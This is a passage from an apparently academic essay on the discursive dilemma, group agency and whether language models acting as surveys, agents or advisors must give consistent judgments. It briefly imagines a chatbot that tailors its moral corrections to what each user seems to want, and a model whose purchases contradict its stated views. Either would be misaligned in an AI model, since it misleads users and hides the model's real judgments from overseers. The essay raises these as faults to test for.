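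However, models are not always more consistent than people. In another of the tests, participants rated how well opposite personality descriptions fitted them. People gave conflicting answers about 8% of the time, while Llama 4 Scout did so 21% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 24%. Such answers aren't always illogical, since someone can be outgoing at work and shy at parties. Chidichimo and colleagues mostly work for a company that sells simulated surveys, so they had no obvious incentive to find these faults.

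Correcting the share of simulated respondents who give each answer does not correct the correlations between answers. When Bang, Kim and Min adjusted the simulated answers to one survey so that the totals for every question matched the real ones, opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as correlated as among people for one open model and 2.4 times for another. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of accuracy on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A small model with extra training on posts by particular groups came closer to the real shares. The same model without that training, but instructed to answer as a member of the group, did marginally better on the correlations, though neither version matched the human pattern.

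Adding randomness lowers the correlations but makes the personas' answers less stable. With one of the open models, personas varied in the usual ways switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions when asked twice, compared with 8% for real people asked again ten days later. Bang, Kim and Min got better results by giving each persona a few lasting disagreements with its own party. On the same survey, this brought the correlations between unrelated issues to within about 10% of the human level, and the personas' answers were almost as stable as people's. The method worked less well with GPT-6.1 Sol, which applied each disagreement to every question on the topic.

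Models can also overstate how far people agree. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, compared seven models with 277 professional philosophers and found that the simulated philosophers disagreed too little, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field similar views. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem. Simulated physicists and philosophers of science gave average answers close to those of more than 500 real ones, but the simulated views were more coherent.

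Simulated discussion may exaggerate agreement further. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle, with each simulated member given a real participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the simulated ones, depending on the model's settings. When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the models couldn't recognise it, the setting with more reasoning still produced almost unanimous groups, and 74% of all its groups agreed on a wrong answer. The result may not extend to debates about farming, because the puzzle has a correct solution, unlike many questions of opinion, and Shao mentions a subjective task that produced too little convergence.

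## Why an agent's judgments must fit together

A simulation of the public is inaccurate if it is more coherent than the real public. For an agent, however, incoherence is a problem, because contradictory judgments make it hard to act on any of them.

### What makes something an agent

List defines an agent as a system that has beliefs and goals and can act on them. The definition comes from *Group Agency* (2011), his and Pettit's fullest statement of their theory. A belief here is any state that represents the system's environment, and a goal is any state that sets what the system tries to achieve.

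List identifies both by what they do, so it doesn't matter what the agent is made of or whether it is conscious. Cats and dogs qualify, and he accepts that even a thermostat might, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on and off. He doesn't see this as a problem, because the definition is deliberately minimal and implies nothing about an agent's moral status.

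Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency* that List and Pettit add three standards of rationality. An agent's beliefs should answer to the evidence, its attitudes should be consistent with one another, and it should act as those attitudes require. The second standard does not constrain a thermostat, which has only one reading and one target and so has nothing to contradict. Consistency starts to matter when a system makes several logically linked judgments.

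### The practical argument

Suppose a system orders food for a canteen, and the manager has told it to buy the cheapest ingredients whose production isn't wrong. It has taken its judgments from the majorities in the farming example, so it accepts p (causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong) and r (factory farming does this), but rejects q (factory farming is wrong). Factory-farmed chicken costs £4 a kilo and free-range chicken £9. Together, p and r imply that factory farming is wrong, which gives the system grounds to avoid the cheaper chicken, but its rejection of q gives it grounds to buy that chicken.

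The system's actions will depend on which judgments it consults. Suppose it reviews animal welfare in odd weeks, using p and r, and reviews prices in even weeks, using its answer to q. Each change of supplier costs £60. If it starts with factory-farmed chicken, it will switch in the first week and switch back in the second. After ten weeks it will have spent £600 on changes and be back with its original supplier. A system that accepted all three propositions would have paid £60 once, and one that gave up p or r would have paid nothing.

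Suppliers could exploit this. A factory farm's sales agent would ask the system to check whether factory farming is wrong, while a free-range farmer would ask it to check p and r. As in Arrow's three-voter example, whoever sets the order of the questions can decide the outcome.

Contradictory judgments support incompatible actions, so an agent has to meet the standards of rationality reasonably well to pursue its goals at all. Pettit therefore calls these standards desiderata of agency.

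Some contradictions do no harm, however. If the canteen system only looked up q, it would buy the cheaper chicken every week, and its acceptance of p and r would make no difference. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, but no working system draws every conclusion it could. Contradictions do harm when a system relies on conflicting judgments in the same series of decisions.

The argument also doesn't show which judgment the system should give up. Dropping r would end the fees, but if r is true, the system would then be consistent but wrong about how the chickens live.

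### The interpretive argument

The other argument starts from how observers predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we often do this by taking what he called the intentional stance. As Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency*, we assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those aims. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits would be hopeless, but a decent player can often anticipate the move by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. On this view, something is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to explain and predict what it does.

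This method doesn't work without some coherence. An observer who thinks the canteen system believes factory farming is wrong will expect it to refuse the cheaper chicken, while one who thinks it believes the opposite will expect it to order the chicken. An observer who ascribes both beliefs can't predict what it will do, and would do better to read the program and find the rule about odd and even weeks. Once the program explains the orders and the supposed beliefs don't, the observer has little reason to ascribe the beliefs.

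Even so, List allows agents local lapses. His examples include cyclical choices, sensitivity to a question's wording, and the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. We can still explain most of what people with such lapses do by what they believe and want, whereas global irrationality would leave no basis for such explanations.

By this test, the canteen system is still an agent if it contradicts itself only about chicken, because its orders for rice, milk and washing-up liquid make sense. It would not be an agent if it went back and forth over every product. List requires only "a modicum of rationality" and doesn't say how much that is. The practical argument is stricter here. The chicken orders cost £600 whether or not the system counts as an agent, so a local contradiction can be a defect even in a system that is still an agent.

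### Whether coherence matters for its own sake

Niko Kolodny (2008), in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, doubts that coherence has any authority of its own. He uses the name "Myth of Formal Coherence" for the idea that some requirements demand only that our beliefs and intentions be formally coherent. On his view, what we ought to believe depends on our reasons. If someone believes p, r and not-q, their mistake is holding whichever belief the reasons don't support, and the clash between the beliefs is a symptom of that mistake. Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, argues similarly that typical cases of incoherence reveal bad dispositions for responding to other kinds of norms.

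The 200% limit on combined support for p, r and not-q also applies to their probabilities, so at least one of them has a probability of two thirds or less. An agent that accepted only claims it had reason to think more than two thirds likely could therefore never accept all three. Its reasons alone would keep it consistent here, without a separate requirement to be coherent. Moen gives the corresponding rule for votes, that with k propositions a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency.

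The threshold rises quickly as the number of claims grows. Suppose an author's book makes 200 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. She has good reason to believe each one, but there is an 87% chance that at least one is false, so she also has good reason to believe that the book contains an error. Her 201 beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the prefaces in which authors apologise for the errors that remain. It supports Kolodny, because the author seems reasonable, and giving up a well-supported belief just to make the set consistent would make her less so.

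However, by the same arithmetic, an agent might need to check for coherence separately. Suppose the canteen system accepts anything more likely than not, and its evidence makes p, r and not-q each 65% likely. This is possible because the total is 195%, which is below the 200% limit. The evidence then supports each judgment, but the system still can't settle on a supplier. One remedy is to act on the probabilities directly, weighing a 35% chance that factory farming is wrong against a saving of £5 a kilo. The system would then have a single figure for q, but its probabilities would still have to be coherent.

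In *Reasons and Rationality* (2015), Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit use group agents to answer Kolodny. In a discursive dilemma, each member can respond well to the reasons, and the majority view on each question can be sensible, but the group's judgments still contradict one another. Considering each question carefully on its own does not prevent this, so the group also needs to attend to how its answers fit together.

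This reply seems to assume that a group's beliefs should be a function of its members' beliefs. Hedden rejects that assumption in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*. He argues that a group's beliefs should depend on its own reasons, such as the evidence available to it, and that this avoids many of the impossibility results. On his approach, the canteen system went wrong at the start by copying survey majorities when it should have looked at evidence about chickens. This diagnosis seems right, but a group usually learns what the evidence is from its members, and their judgments are part of the evidence, so the group may still have to combine conflicting opinions.

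These philosophers disagree about why a single agent shouldn't hold p, r and not-q, but none of their arguments gives the canteen system a reason to leave its judgments as they are. Kolodny would have it recheck the evidence for each judgment. Buchak and Pettit would add that someone has to compare the judgments, or the system may never detect that it needs to recheck them.

### Rationality without a plan

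In *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), Gerald Gaus objected to the emphasis on consistency. He borrowed a distinction from economics between constructivist and ecological rationality. A constructivist treats a group as rational if it reasons its way to decisions as a careful person would, with premises that support its conclusions. On an ecological account, a set of rules is rational if it works well in its environment, even if nobody designed it or could state the principles behind it. Gaus thought that List and Pettit had assumed the constructivist standard, and that many successful institutions don't meet it.

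The objection has some force. Suppose the canteen had no ordering system, only five cooks who each bought the food for one day of the week. Some refuse factory-farmed meat and others don't mind it. The week's orders, read as a single policy, would be contradictory, but the diners eat well, costs are steady, and people who care about animals know which days to come. Forcing the cooks to agree on one theory of animal ethics might make things worse.

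List and Pettit replied to Gaus in the same year. List later cited that reply when he explained that groups should not have to meet stricter rationality requirements than individual people, who show many local lapses. This removes much of the disagreement, because a group can leave some of its judgments unreconciled and still be an agent.

The five cooks also don't share a set of judgments. Each cook acts on a consistent view on her own day, so the week's orders are closer to a poll than to one agent's plan. The ordering system placed all the orders itself, and it kept undoing its own purchases. By Gaus's own test, a set of rules that costs £60 a week and can be exploited by any supplier is a poor fit for its environment.

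### Whether groups are agents at all

Moen grants that agents should be coherent but denies that groups are agents. His argument relies on strategic voting, and the food cooperative from the second section illustrates it. The cooperative derives its view of q from members' votes on p and r, so if members vote honestly, it is committed to the view that factory farming is wrong, which most of them reject.

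The members who accept p but reject r can foresee this. If they care more about whether the shop sells meat than about the cooperative's official principles, they can vote against p as well, even though they believe it. Support for p then falls to 34%, and the cooperative reaches the conclusion they want. Those who accept only r can likewise vote against r. If both groups do this, the cooperative's official position is that factory farming does not cause animals serious pain for a minor benefit, although 67% of its members believe that it does.

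Moen draws two conclusions. First, the members' preferences settled the outcome, and the cooperative ended up with the majority's view of q, so the procedure did not give the group a mind of its own as it was supposed to. Second, treating the group as an agent leads to bad predictions. We expect an agent to change its mind when the evidence changes, but a new report on conditions in chicken sheds would not alter the cooperative's position on r, because the members weren't voting on the evidence. We can explain the result only by looking at what the individuals wanted. Moen adds that no voting procedure can generally remove the incentive to misrepresent one's views. List and Pettit suggest two ways members might come to prefer honest voting, but he doubts that either would work in practice.

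List's allowance for local lapses is a partial reply. If members vote strategically now and then, the group will hold some odd beliefs, as people do, and treating it as an agent may still be useful most of the time. How often members of real groups do this is an empirical question that an argument about incentives can't settle. Moen also accepts that it may be right to hold groups responsible for what they do.

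### Evidence from the Supreme Court

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* approaches the same question by looking at how judges treat past US Supreme Court decisions. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), for example, five of the nine justices upheld a law that let District of Columbia residents sue people from the states in federal court. They relied on two different grounds, and most of the court rejected each one, so the law stands without an explanation that a majority accepted.

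The study focuses on cases in which most of the justices shared an intermediate reason for the decision but disagreed about what supported it. These cases have three holdings to compare: the majority's shared rationale, the premise from which the "plurality" (the group announcing the court's judgment) derived it, and the different premise used by the justices who concurred. By the study's reasoning, later judges should give the rationale and its stated premises equal weight if they regard the court as a single rational agent, but should give the majority's rationale more weight if they regard the court as a set of people who vote.

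The researchers read 146 discursive dilemmas from an existing list covering 1946 to 2010 and found five suitable cases. They used OpenAI's o3 model to search court databases for others. It proposed 24 cases, of which 15 passed a manual check. The two sources together gave 16 cases, but two were too recent to have citations in the database, which left 14. GPT-5 then classified each later citation of a holding as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral citations and gave each holding a score that rises with the balance of positive over negative ones.

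| Majority rationale compared with | Higher score | Tie | Lower score | Median difference | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality's premise | 9 cases | 2 | 3 | 0.034 | about 0.04 |
| Concurrence's premise | 11 cases | 1 | 2 | 0.030 | about 0.01 |

The majority rationale did better than both premises in only 7 of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether it tends to beat both gave a p-value of 0.073, which is the probability of results at least this favourable to the rationale if there were no difference. That misses the usual 5% threshold, and counting ties against the rationale raised the p-value to 0.212. The study's estimate of the probability that a randomly selected case favours the rationale over the plurality's premise is about 80%, although only 64% of its own cases did. The evidence weakly favours voters over a group mind.

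The pattern may have another explanation. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court told lower courts to follow the narrowest grounds on which the justices in the majority had agreed to a judgment. A judge who follows that instruction has a reason to discount a premise that most justices rejected, whatever she thinks about group minds. An agent also need not be equally committed to everything it believes. For example, a person may be sure that a contract is void but much less sure which of two defects makes it void.

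The study concludes that the discursive dilemma is a problem of institutional design and doesn't show that groups have minds. Even if that's correct, there is still a practical case for coherence. Legal scholars cited in the study report that dilemma decisions produce confusing precedents. After *Tidewater*, some courts followed the justices' votes on the separate issues and others followed the outcome. Lower courts have to act on what the Supreme Court decides, so its incoherence causes them problems whether or not it is an agent.

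### When a language model acts

Doubts about group minds don't transfer directly to language models. Moen's argument depends on the claim that groups, unlike individuals, are made up of agents who vote with their own aims in view. A model may have learned from the writing of millions of people, but those people don't vote on its answers. The question is whether the model itself fits List and Pettit's definition.

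| Part of the definition | Model that only answers questions | Same model ordering for the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| States that represent the environment | Information from training and from the user's message | Also current prices, stock and the results of earlier orders |
| States that set goals | At least a tendency to give the kind of answer its training rewarded | Also the manager's aims, which it pursues from week to week |
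| Capacity to act | Producing text | Also placing and cancelling orders |

A model that only answers questions meets part of the definition, because List counts speech as a way of intervening in the world, so producing an answer can be an action. But the definition also admits thermostats, and satisfying it in this minimal sense doesn't show that the model has a view about factory farming that guides anything else it does. When someone asks such a model about q, its reply may be the only thing that depends on its judgment. If the reply conflicts with what it said about p and r, the plan that might fail as a result belongs to the person who asked, not to the model.

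Once the model can place orders, its judgment about q helps determine what the canteen buys, and it faces the consequences of each week's decision the following week. The practical argument then applies in full to the judgments that guide the orders, which may differ from the ones the model states. A model that tells the manager factory farming is wrong but buys the cheaper chicken every week is acting consistently on the assumption that it isn't wrong. The manager could discover this from the model's purchase records but not by questioning it.

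The manager can also decide the moral question herself. If she says she has no objection to factory farming, the model can follow her policy without reaching a verdict on q, much as Raz's meat-eater could apply his friend's vegetarian principles without sharing them. It must still apply her instructions consistently. If she says only "don't buy anything that is wrong to buy", she leaves q to the model, which has to reconcile its answer with p and r before it chooses a supplier.

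## Speaking with one voice

A language model that only answers questions doesn't carry out plans of its own that contradictions could spoil. It may still owe its users consistency, because it presents its answers as those of a single speaker. Kornhauser and Sager debated a version of this idea with List and Pettit in 2004 and 2005, when they asked which groups have to be coherent in the way a single person does.

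### Dworkin's idea of integrity

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the demand to speak with one voice its best-known form in *Law's Empire* (1986). We often respect people who live by their principles even when we think the principles are mistaken. Dworkin similarly asked the state to act on "a single, coherent set of principles" even though its citizens disagree about justice (quoted in Waldron 2019, *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*). He called this integrity. He compared judges to people who each write one chapter of a novel and try to make the whole read like the work of one author.

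He did not ask the same of society. In a later essay, he argued that a community's moral climate comes from countless individual decisions, which are not acts of government and so need not fit together. On this view, the public in the farming example can go on accepting p (causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong) and r (factory farming does this) while rejecting q (factory farming is wrong), but a government cannot base its farming laws on all three judgments.

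Dworkin demanded integrity of states because they coerce people. He argued that this coercion is legitimate only if the state belongs to a community that treats its established principles as binding in new cases. Waldron finds gaps in the argument and points out that Dworkin's last major work of philosophy, published in 2011, barely mentions political integrity. A chatbot doesn't fine or imprison anyone, so any case for requiring integrity of it would need a different argument, even if Dworkin's were sound.

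### Three kinds of group decision

Kornhauser and Sager doubted that every group decision should meet Dworkin's standard, or the related one that Pettit had proposed for democratic bodies. They began with three friends choosing a restaurant:

| | Which has better food? | What should decide? | Where to eat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia | Bistro | Food | Bistro |
| Lisa | Ribs-R-Us | Food | Ribs-R-Us |
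| Jane | Ribs-R-Us | Convenience | Bistro |
| Majority | Ribs-R-Us | Food | Bistro |

The majority's reasons point to Ribs-R-Us, but two of the three friends want the Bistro. Kornhauser and Sager say the friends should simply go to the Bistro, and that the case is "paradoxical in form only". Following the majority's choice treats the friends as equals and roughly maximises their welfare. It would be bizarre to stop Jane from voting for the nearer place because the others care more about food. Each friend has the final say about her own preferences, so Lisa has no reason to reconsider hers when she learns that Patricia's are different. Kornhauser and Sager think many decisions about public spending are like this.

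In their next case, three experts consider a drastic cut in car emissions. All three agree that the cut is justified if and only if warming would be disastrous with present technology and no new technology will prevent the disaster. One expert accepts both conditions. Another expects disaster with present technology but thinks new technology will prevent it. The third expects neither the disaster nor the new technology. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes the cut.

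These are judgments of fact, which can be mistaken in a way that preferences can't, so the experts' reasons matter. But Kornhauser and Sager deny that the group should always follow its majorities on the conditions. Suppose the expert who accepts both conditions is only 60% sure of each, and that the two are independent. She should put the chance that both hold at 36% and oppose the cut like her colleagues. The panel would then oppose the cut unanimously, even though it would still accept each condition by two votes to one. With other levels of confidence, voting on the conditions would be the better method. Kornhauser and Sager cite a formal result by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz that neither method is always better at finding the truth.

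Their last case is about values. A third of a community thinks abortion takes a person's life and wants to keep a restrictive law. Another third would relax the law for the sake of gender equality, and the rest would relax it for the sake of personal autonomy. Neither group of reformers accepts the other's argument. So most people reject the argument from equality, most reject the argument from autonomy, and most want to relax the law.

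Kornhauser and Sager argue that moral reasoning can go from judgments to principles as well as from principles to judgments. People may be surer that a law is unjust than of any principle that explains why, and they may revise the principle to fit the judgment. The reformers' shared conviction that the law is unjust can then be the community's reason for changing it. This is a reply to the objection that a community should not change its law without a reason that most of its members accept. The majority's position also isn't strictly contradictory unless most people believe that equality and autonomy are the only possible grounds for reform. Contradiction is harder to avoid in the farming example, because p and r imply q whatever other reasons anyone might find.

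Kornhauser and Sager add that it is hard to confine the demand to one decision at a time. Suppose a legislature votes on reasons and passes three laws. The first is justified only if A is true and B is false, the second only if both are false, and the third only if both are true. The reasons for each law are coherent, but the legislature has both affirmed and denied A, and done the same with B. It can't honestly tell an objector that it is committed to the reasons for any one law. If integrity matters within a decision, it seems to matter across decisions too. Kornhauser and Sager doubt that real legislatures could achieve integrity across decisions or should want to.

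They also ask whose integrity counts when one group acts for another. Legislators may be split as in the abortion case even if two thirds of the public want the reform for the same reason. If the legislature voted on each reason separately, it would keep its own record coherent but defeat a law that the public had a coherent reason to want.

### List and Pettit on personification

In their 2005 reply, List and Pettit read Kornhauser and Sager as limiting the demand for integrity to judgments of value. This is a little unfair, since Kornhauser and Sager had doubts about reasons-first voting on those judgments too. List and Pettit think the demand can arise in all three cases, depending on whether people personify the group. To personify a group is to treat it as one continuing speaker that understands its judgments and can be held to them. The group has to grasp what its judgments imply, rather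 than being a "mere parroting device", and it has to claim to speak with one voice over time.

Suppose the three friends in the restaurant case start publishing a guide under a joint name. In it, they say that they rank restaurants purely by food and that Ribs-R-Us has the better food, but they rank the Bistro first. Readers would rightly complain, even though none of the friends has changed her mind. The same could happen to the experts. If a ministry surveys them, it can publish their conflicting majorities as survey results. If they form a standing panel that issues findings in its own name, they will have to explain how the panel can accept both conditions and reject the cut.

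I think this shows that the subject of a decision doesn't settle whether the group needs to be consistent. That point doesn't answer everything in Kornhauser and Sager's paper, because much of their criticism concerns which judgments should prevail. Consistency requires only that the group give something up. The restaurant guide could rank Ribs-R-Us first, or it could announce that convenience also counts. Pettit's own later proposal, in *Five elements of group agency* (2023), allows for this. Members check each new vote against earlier ones, and if they find a conflict, they may reject any of the votes involved, including the latest.

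The idea that a crowd can become one speaker is much older. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that a multitude becomes one person when a single representative speaks for it, and that "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" makes it one. The members can disagree about everything else as long as they accept someone's word as the group's. Pettit explains that the representative's statements create the group's views rather than describe views it already has, because the members have agreed to act on what the representative says.

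Hobbes thought that a majority vote could do the same job as a single representative. Pettit objects that the discursive dilemma makes a majority's voice unreliable as a guide. A chatbot that follows the majority on every question speaks in the way Hobbes recommended, so it has the same problem. The public also never agreed to let it speak for them, as Hobbes required. If there is a single speaker here, it must be the chatbot or the company behind it, not the public whose opinions it copies.

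### Whether a chatbot accepts the logic

A telephone line that plays recorded poll results would be a mere parroting device. A caller could hear that p is true, that r is true and that q is false, but could not get an explanation. By contrast, a user who asks a current chatbot whether anyone who accepts p and r must accept q will get a yes, and can also get the reasons.

The chatbot could recognise an implication when asked without being guided by it, so a better test is to show it its own three answers and ask how they fit together. It might give one up, or explain that it meant p as a rule with exceptions, in which case the answers never conflicted. Either way, it treats the logic as binding on what it says. If it repeats all three answers with the same confidence, it is more like the recording.

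A chatbot can also pass this test by fitting its answer to the user. Suppose it gives up p for a user who seems fond of cheap chicken and gives up its rejection of q for a user who seems to be vegetarian. Each user sees a sensible correction, but the chatbot is repeating what the user expects to hear, as it earlier repeated the survey, and not applying any view of its own about farming. To catch this, a tester would have to give the chatbot the same conflict several times with different hints about the user's views.

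List and Pettit's requirement, like their definition of agency, does not depend on consciousness. I think current models meet it well enough to be open to criticism. If a speaker can see that its answers conflict once someone lists them, we can fairly ask why it gave them.

### How long a chatbot remains one speaker

The period over which a chatbot speaks with one voice is less clear. It might be a single conversation, one user's whole history with the product, or as long as the company offers the same model to anybody. Two imaginary chatbots show why the period matters. The majority chatbot gives the majority answer to each question in the farming survey. The sampling chatbot picks one respondent at random at the start of a conversation and answers as that person throughout.

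| Who asks about p, r and q | Majority chatbot | Sampling chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| One user, in one conversation | Always contradicts itself | Never contradicts itself |
| One user, in three separate conversations | Always contradicts itself | Contradicts itself about 30% of the time |
| Many users, one question each | Its answers conflict, but each user sees only one | Gives some users "yes" and others "no" to the same question |

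(The 30% is the chance of drawing someone who accepts p, then someone who accepts r, then someone who rejects q, or 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.66.)

If each conversation has its own speaker, the sampling chatbot is blameless. Its speakers are like the survey's respondents, who disagree with each other but not with themselves. If one speaker addresses all users, the sampling chatbot looks worse than the majority chatbot, because it contradicts itself even about p alone.

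The majority chatbot can't use the same defence. Someone who asks it only about q gets a single answer, which contradicts nothing, but if they had also asked about p and r, the same conversation would have produced the other two answers. So even if each conversation counts as a separate short-lived speaker, every one of those speakers would give inconsistent answers to the three questions, a combination of views that no respondent in the survey holds.

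The case for treating a chatbot's answers to one user as those of a single speaker is strongest when the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. A user who got an answer about p on Monday may rely on it on Wednesday, and a chatbot with access to that answer can take it into account. Without memory the chatbot can't do this, but the user still sees the same name on the screen and may not know that the chatbot has no access to Monday's answer. A speaker can also change its mind, so a chatbot that rejects q on Wednesday because it has reconsidered p isn't contradicting itself, provided that it would now reject p as well. The majority chatbot has not reconsidered anything, and it would accept p again on Thursday.

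Different users may need different answers to "Should I give up chicken?", since the answer may depend on a person's health or budget, but whether q is true doesn't depend on who asks. Still, nobody receives the conflicting answers together, so no single user is in a position to complain. Waldron asks why law should be like Dworkin's chain novel rather than a collection of short stories, and one could ask the same about a chatbot's conversations with strangers. One answer is that the company sells them all as the work of one author. It gives the model a name, describes its character, and invites each new user to trust it because of how it has answered others.

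### Newsreaders and spokespeople

One could object that this argument gives too much weight to a chatbot's use of the first person, which is only a style of speaking and can't create an obligation. A newsreader also speaks with one voice, but if she announces on Monday that a minister will resign and on Tuesday that he won't, nobody accuses her of holding contradictory beliefs. A press officer can likewise set out a company's policy fluently and confidently without believing it.

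The objection is right about style. We know that other people decided what the newsreader would say, so we take the complaint to them instead of blaming her. A newsroom that broadcast both stories would have to say which was wrong, or explain what had changed between Monday and Tuesday. So the example shows only that the obligation that comes with a single voice may fall on someone other than the person talking.

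Pettit's distinction between reporting an attitude and avowing it helps to explain why. Suppose I report that I believe something, much as I might report what my neighbour believes, and then act as if it were false. I can say that I misread my own mind or that I have changed it since. If I avow the belief, I give up the first excuse but keep the second. Someone who pledges gives up both, which Pettit thinks is possible for intentions but not for beliefs, because nobody can rule out new evidence. A group's authorised voice can only avow or pledge, because its words settle what the group thinks and so can't get the group's opinion wrong.

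A chatbot's excuses similarly depend on its wording. If it says "most people don't think factory farming is wrong" and this turns out to be false, it can blame a bad poll. If it says "factory farming isn't wrong", it can't blame a poll, because that claim isn't about what people think. It can still withdraw the claim, but then it has to answer for what it said about p and r. The difference between a verdict and an attributed report is more than a matter of style, because a speaker who gives a verdict invites the listener to rely on the claim itself, much as someone who makes a promise invites the listener to rely on it.

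A chatbot may still be a sort of newsreader for the company that trained it. The company would then owe users consistency, and the same answers would still have to fit together. But a newsroom wrote or approved each sentence and can say what it meant, whereas no one at the company chose the chatbot's reply about chickens on Wednesday. A user who wants to know which of the three answers to believe may have nobody to ask except the chatbot.

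### What Wikipedia says in its own voice

Wikipedia has had to decide what a single voice can say on behalf of many people. Its neutrality policy tells editors not to state opinions in "Wikipedia's voice" and to attribute them to whoever holds them. An article shouldn't state even that genocide is evil, but it may report that a named person has called it evil. Editors should also treat an assertion as an opinion if reliable sources seriously dispute it. They should state uncontested facts directly, without presenting them as opinions. The policy allows "most people think" only if a published survey supports it.

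Under these rules, an article on factory farming would have to attribute both p and q, and it would treat the two parts of r differently. Whether the animals are in serious pain is a factual question, which the article could answer in its own voice if reliable sources agreed. The claim that cheap meat is only a minor benefit is an opinion, so it would need attribution. The article could report the contradictory majority views as survey results.

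The policy also tells editors to give each view as much weight as it has in reliable sources, regardless of how popular it is among readers or editors. This doesn't guarantee consistency, since experts can produce contradictory majorities too, but on disputed questions it leads editors to report who holds each view rather than give a verdict.

When articles contradict one another in Wikipedia's own voice, editors treat it as an error, even if different people wrote the articles and no reader has compared them. Wikipedia has a warning label for articles that contradict another article. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, describes a research project that collected about 1,200 articles with either this label or one of two labels for contradictions within an article.

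Many contradictions have no label. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700 facts from English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicts. The system flagged 44 of the facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3%. This is a minimum, because the system may have missed some. In an example from a related dataset, one article says a French nobleman received a dukedom in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates its creation to 1492. Semnani and colleagues regard such conflicts as mistakes that editors should correct by checking the original sources.

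They do not count differences between attributed beliefs as contradictions. Their system sometimes flagged pairs like "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round", and they list these flags among its errors. So a contradiction between articles is a fault only if Wikipedia itself asserts both claims.

This is the widest of the three spans because it covers what one speaker tells all readers. An encyclopedia's editors understand its text, even though the encyclopedia itself doesn't, and they have taken responsibility for making the articles agree. People could ask this of Wikipedia's editors without first deciding whether Wikipedia has a mind. A company could likewise take responsibility for making a chatbot's answers agree without settling whether the model understands anything.

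A chatbot's contradictions would be harder to deal with than Wikipedia's. Anyone can open two Wikipedia articles side by side and label the conflict, whereas conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and only the company can compare them on a large scale. Wikipedia can also avoid giving a verdict on q by listing who holds which view, but someone who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to buy the £4 chicken may still want an answer after reading the list.

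## What advice requires

A shopper who asks a chatbot whether to buy the £4 chicken wants an answer that helps her decide, not a poll, and she will do the shopping herself. Advice therefore falls between reporting, where it is no fault if the majority opinions reported contradict each other, and acting, where contradictory judgments interfere with an agent's own plans. An advisor may have no such plans, so any fault in contradicting itself must lie in how its answers affect the person who relies on them.

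### The argument from advice

One argument for requiring consistency of an advisor has three premises:

1. An advisor offers its answers as grounds for belief or action.
2. Anyone who accepts an inconsistent set of answers is certain to believe something false, or to have a plan that nobody could carry out.
3. An advisor that can foresee this should not give a user the whole set without a warning.

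So a chatbot should not tell the shopper that causing animals serious pain for a minor benefit is wrong, that factory farming does this, and that factory farming isn't wrong, without warning her that the three claims conflict.

The premise about grounds holds for verdicts, but not everything a chatbot produces is a verdict. A student preparing for a debate may ask for the best case for p and then the best case against it, and nobody should expect the two to agree. Many philosophers also doubt that people should adopt moral beliefs on someone else's word. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggest that it would be odd to believe eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. They distinguish deferring to an advisor from being convinced by the advisor's reasons. Advice supplies grounds for belief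 either way, but a contradiction is more dangerous to someone who defers, because a user who weighs the case for each answer has a fair chance of noticing that the cases conflict.

An inconsistent set contains a falsehood by definition, but the point about plans needs an example. Suppose the shopper has promised her daughter never to buy food that is wrong to produce, and has promised her flatmate always to buy the cheapest food that isn't wrong to produce. Given p and r, her promise to her daughter requires her to buy the free-range chicken, but given not-q, her promise to her flatmate requires her to buy the factory-farmed one. Someone who thinks that moral claims are neither true nor false can set aside the point about false beliefs and still accept the point about plans.

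The premise about foresight can apply even to a chatbot that can't remember earlier conversations, because its developer can ask it all three questions in an afternoon. A warning would satisfy the premise, which doesn't require the advisor to give up any of its answers.

### Users who ask only one question

Many people will ask the chatbot about q and never mention p or r. They get one answer, which can't contradict itself, so the argument doesn't seem to apply to them.

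However, these users already have opinions. In the farming example, every respondent agrees with the majority on exactly two of the three questions. Those who accept all three propositions, for instance, differ from it only on q. So if a respondent asks the majority chatbot a single question, either the answer is what she already thought, or she changes her mind and her views become inconsistent, because she now accepts p, r and not-q.

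This doesn't depend on the exact percentages. No consistent person can agree with all three majority answers, so anyone who agrees with two of them would contradict herself by accepting the third.

She might adjust her other views. Someone who rejected p until the chatbot persuaded her of it may then infer q from p and r. She has reasoned well from the chatbot's answer, but the same chatbot would tell her that q is false.

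The objection does show that an advisor often can't tell whether a particular user will end up with a contradiction, because it doesn't know what else she believes. But it can foresee that some users will. Anyone with the full survey results knows that 34% of respondents already accept p and r, and that telling them not-q risks leading them into a contradiction.

### When the inconsistent answers are more accurate

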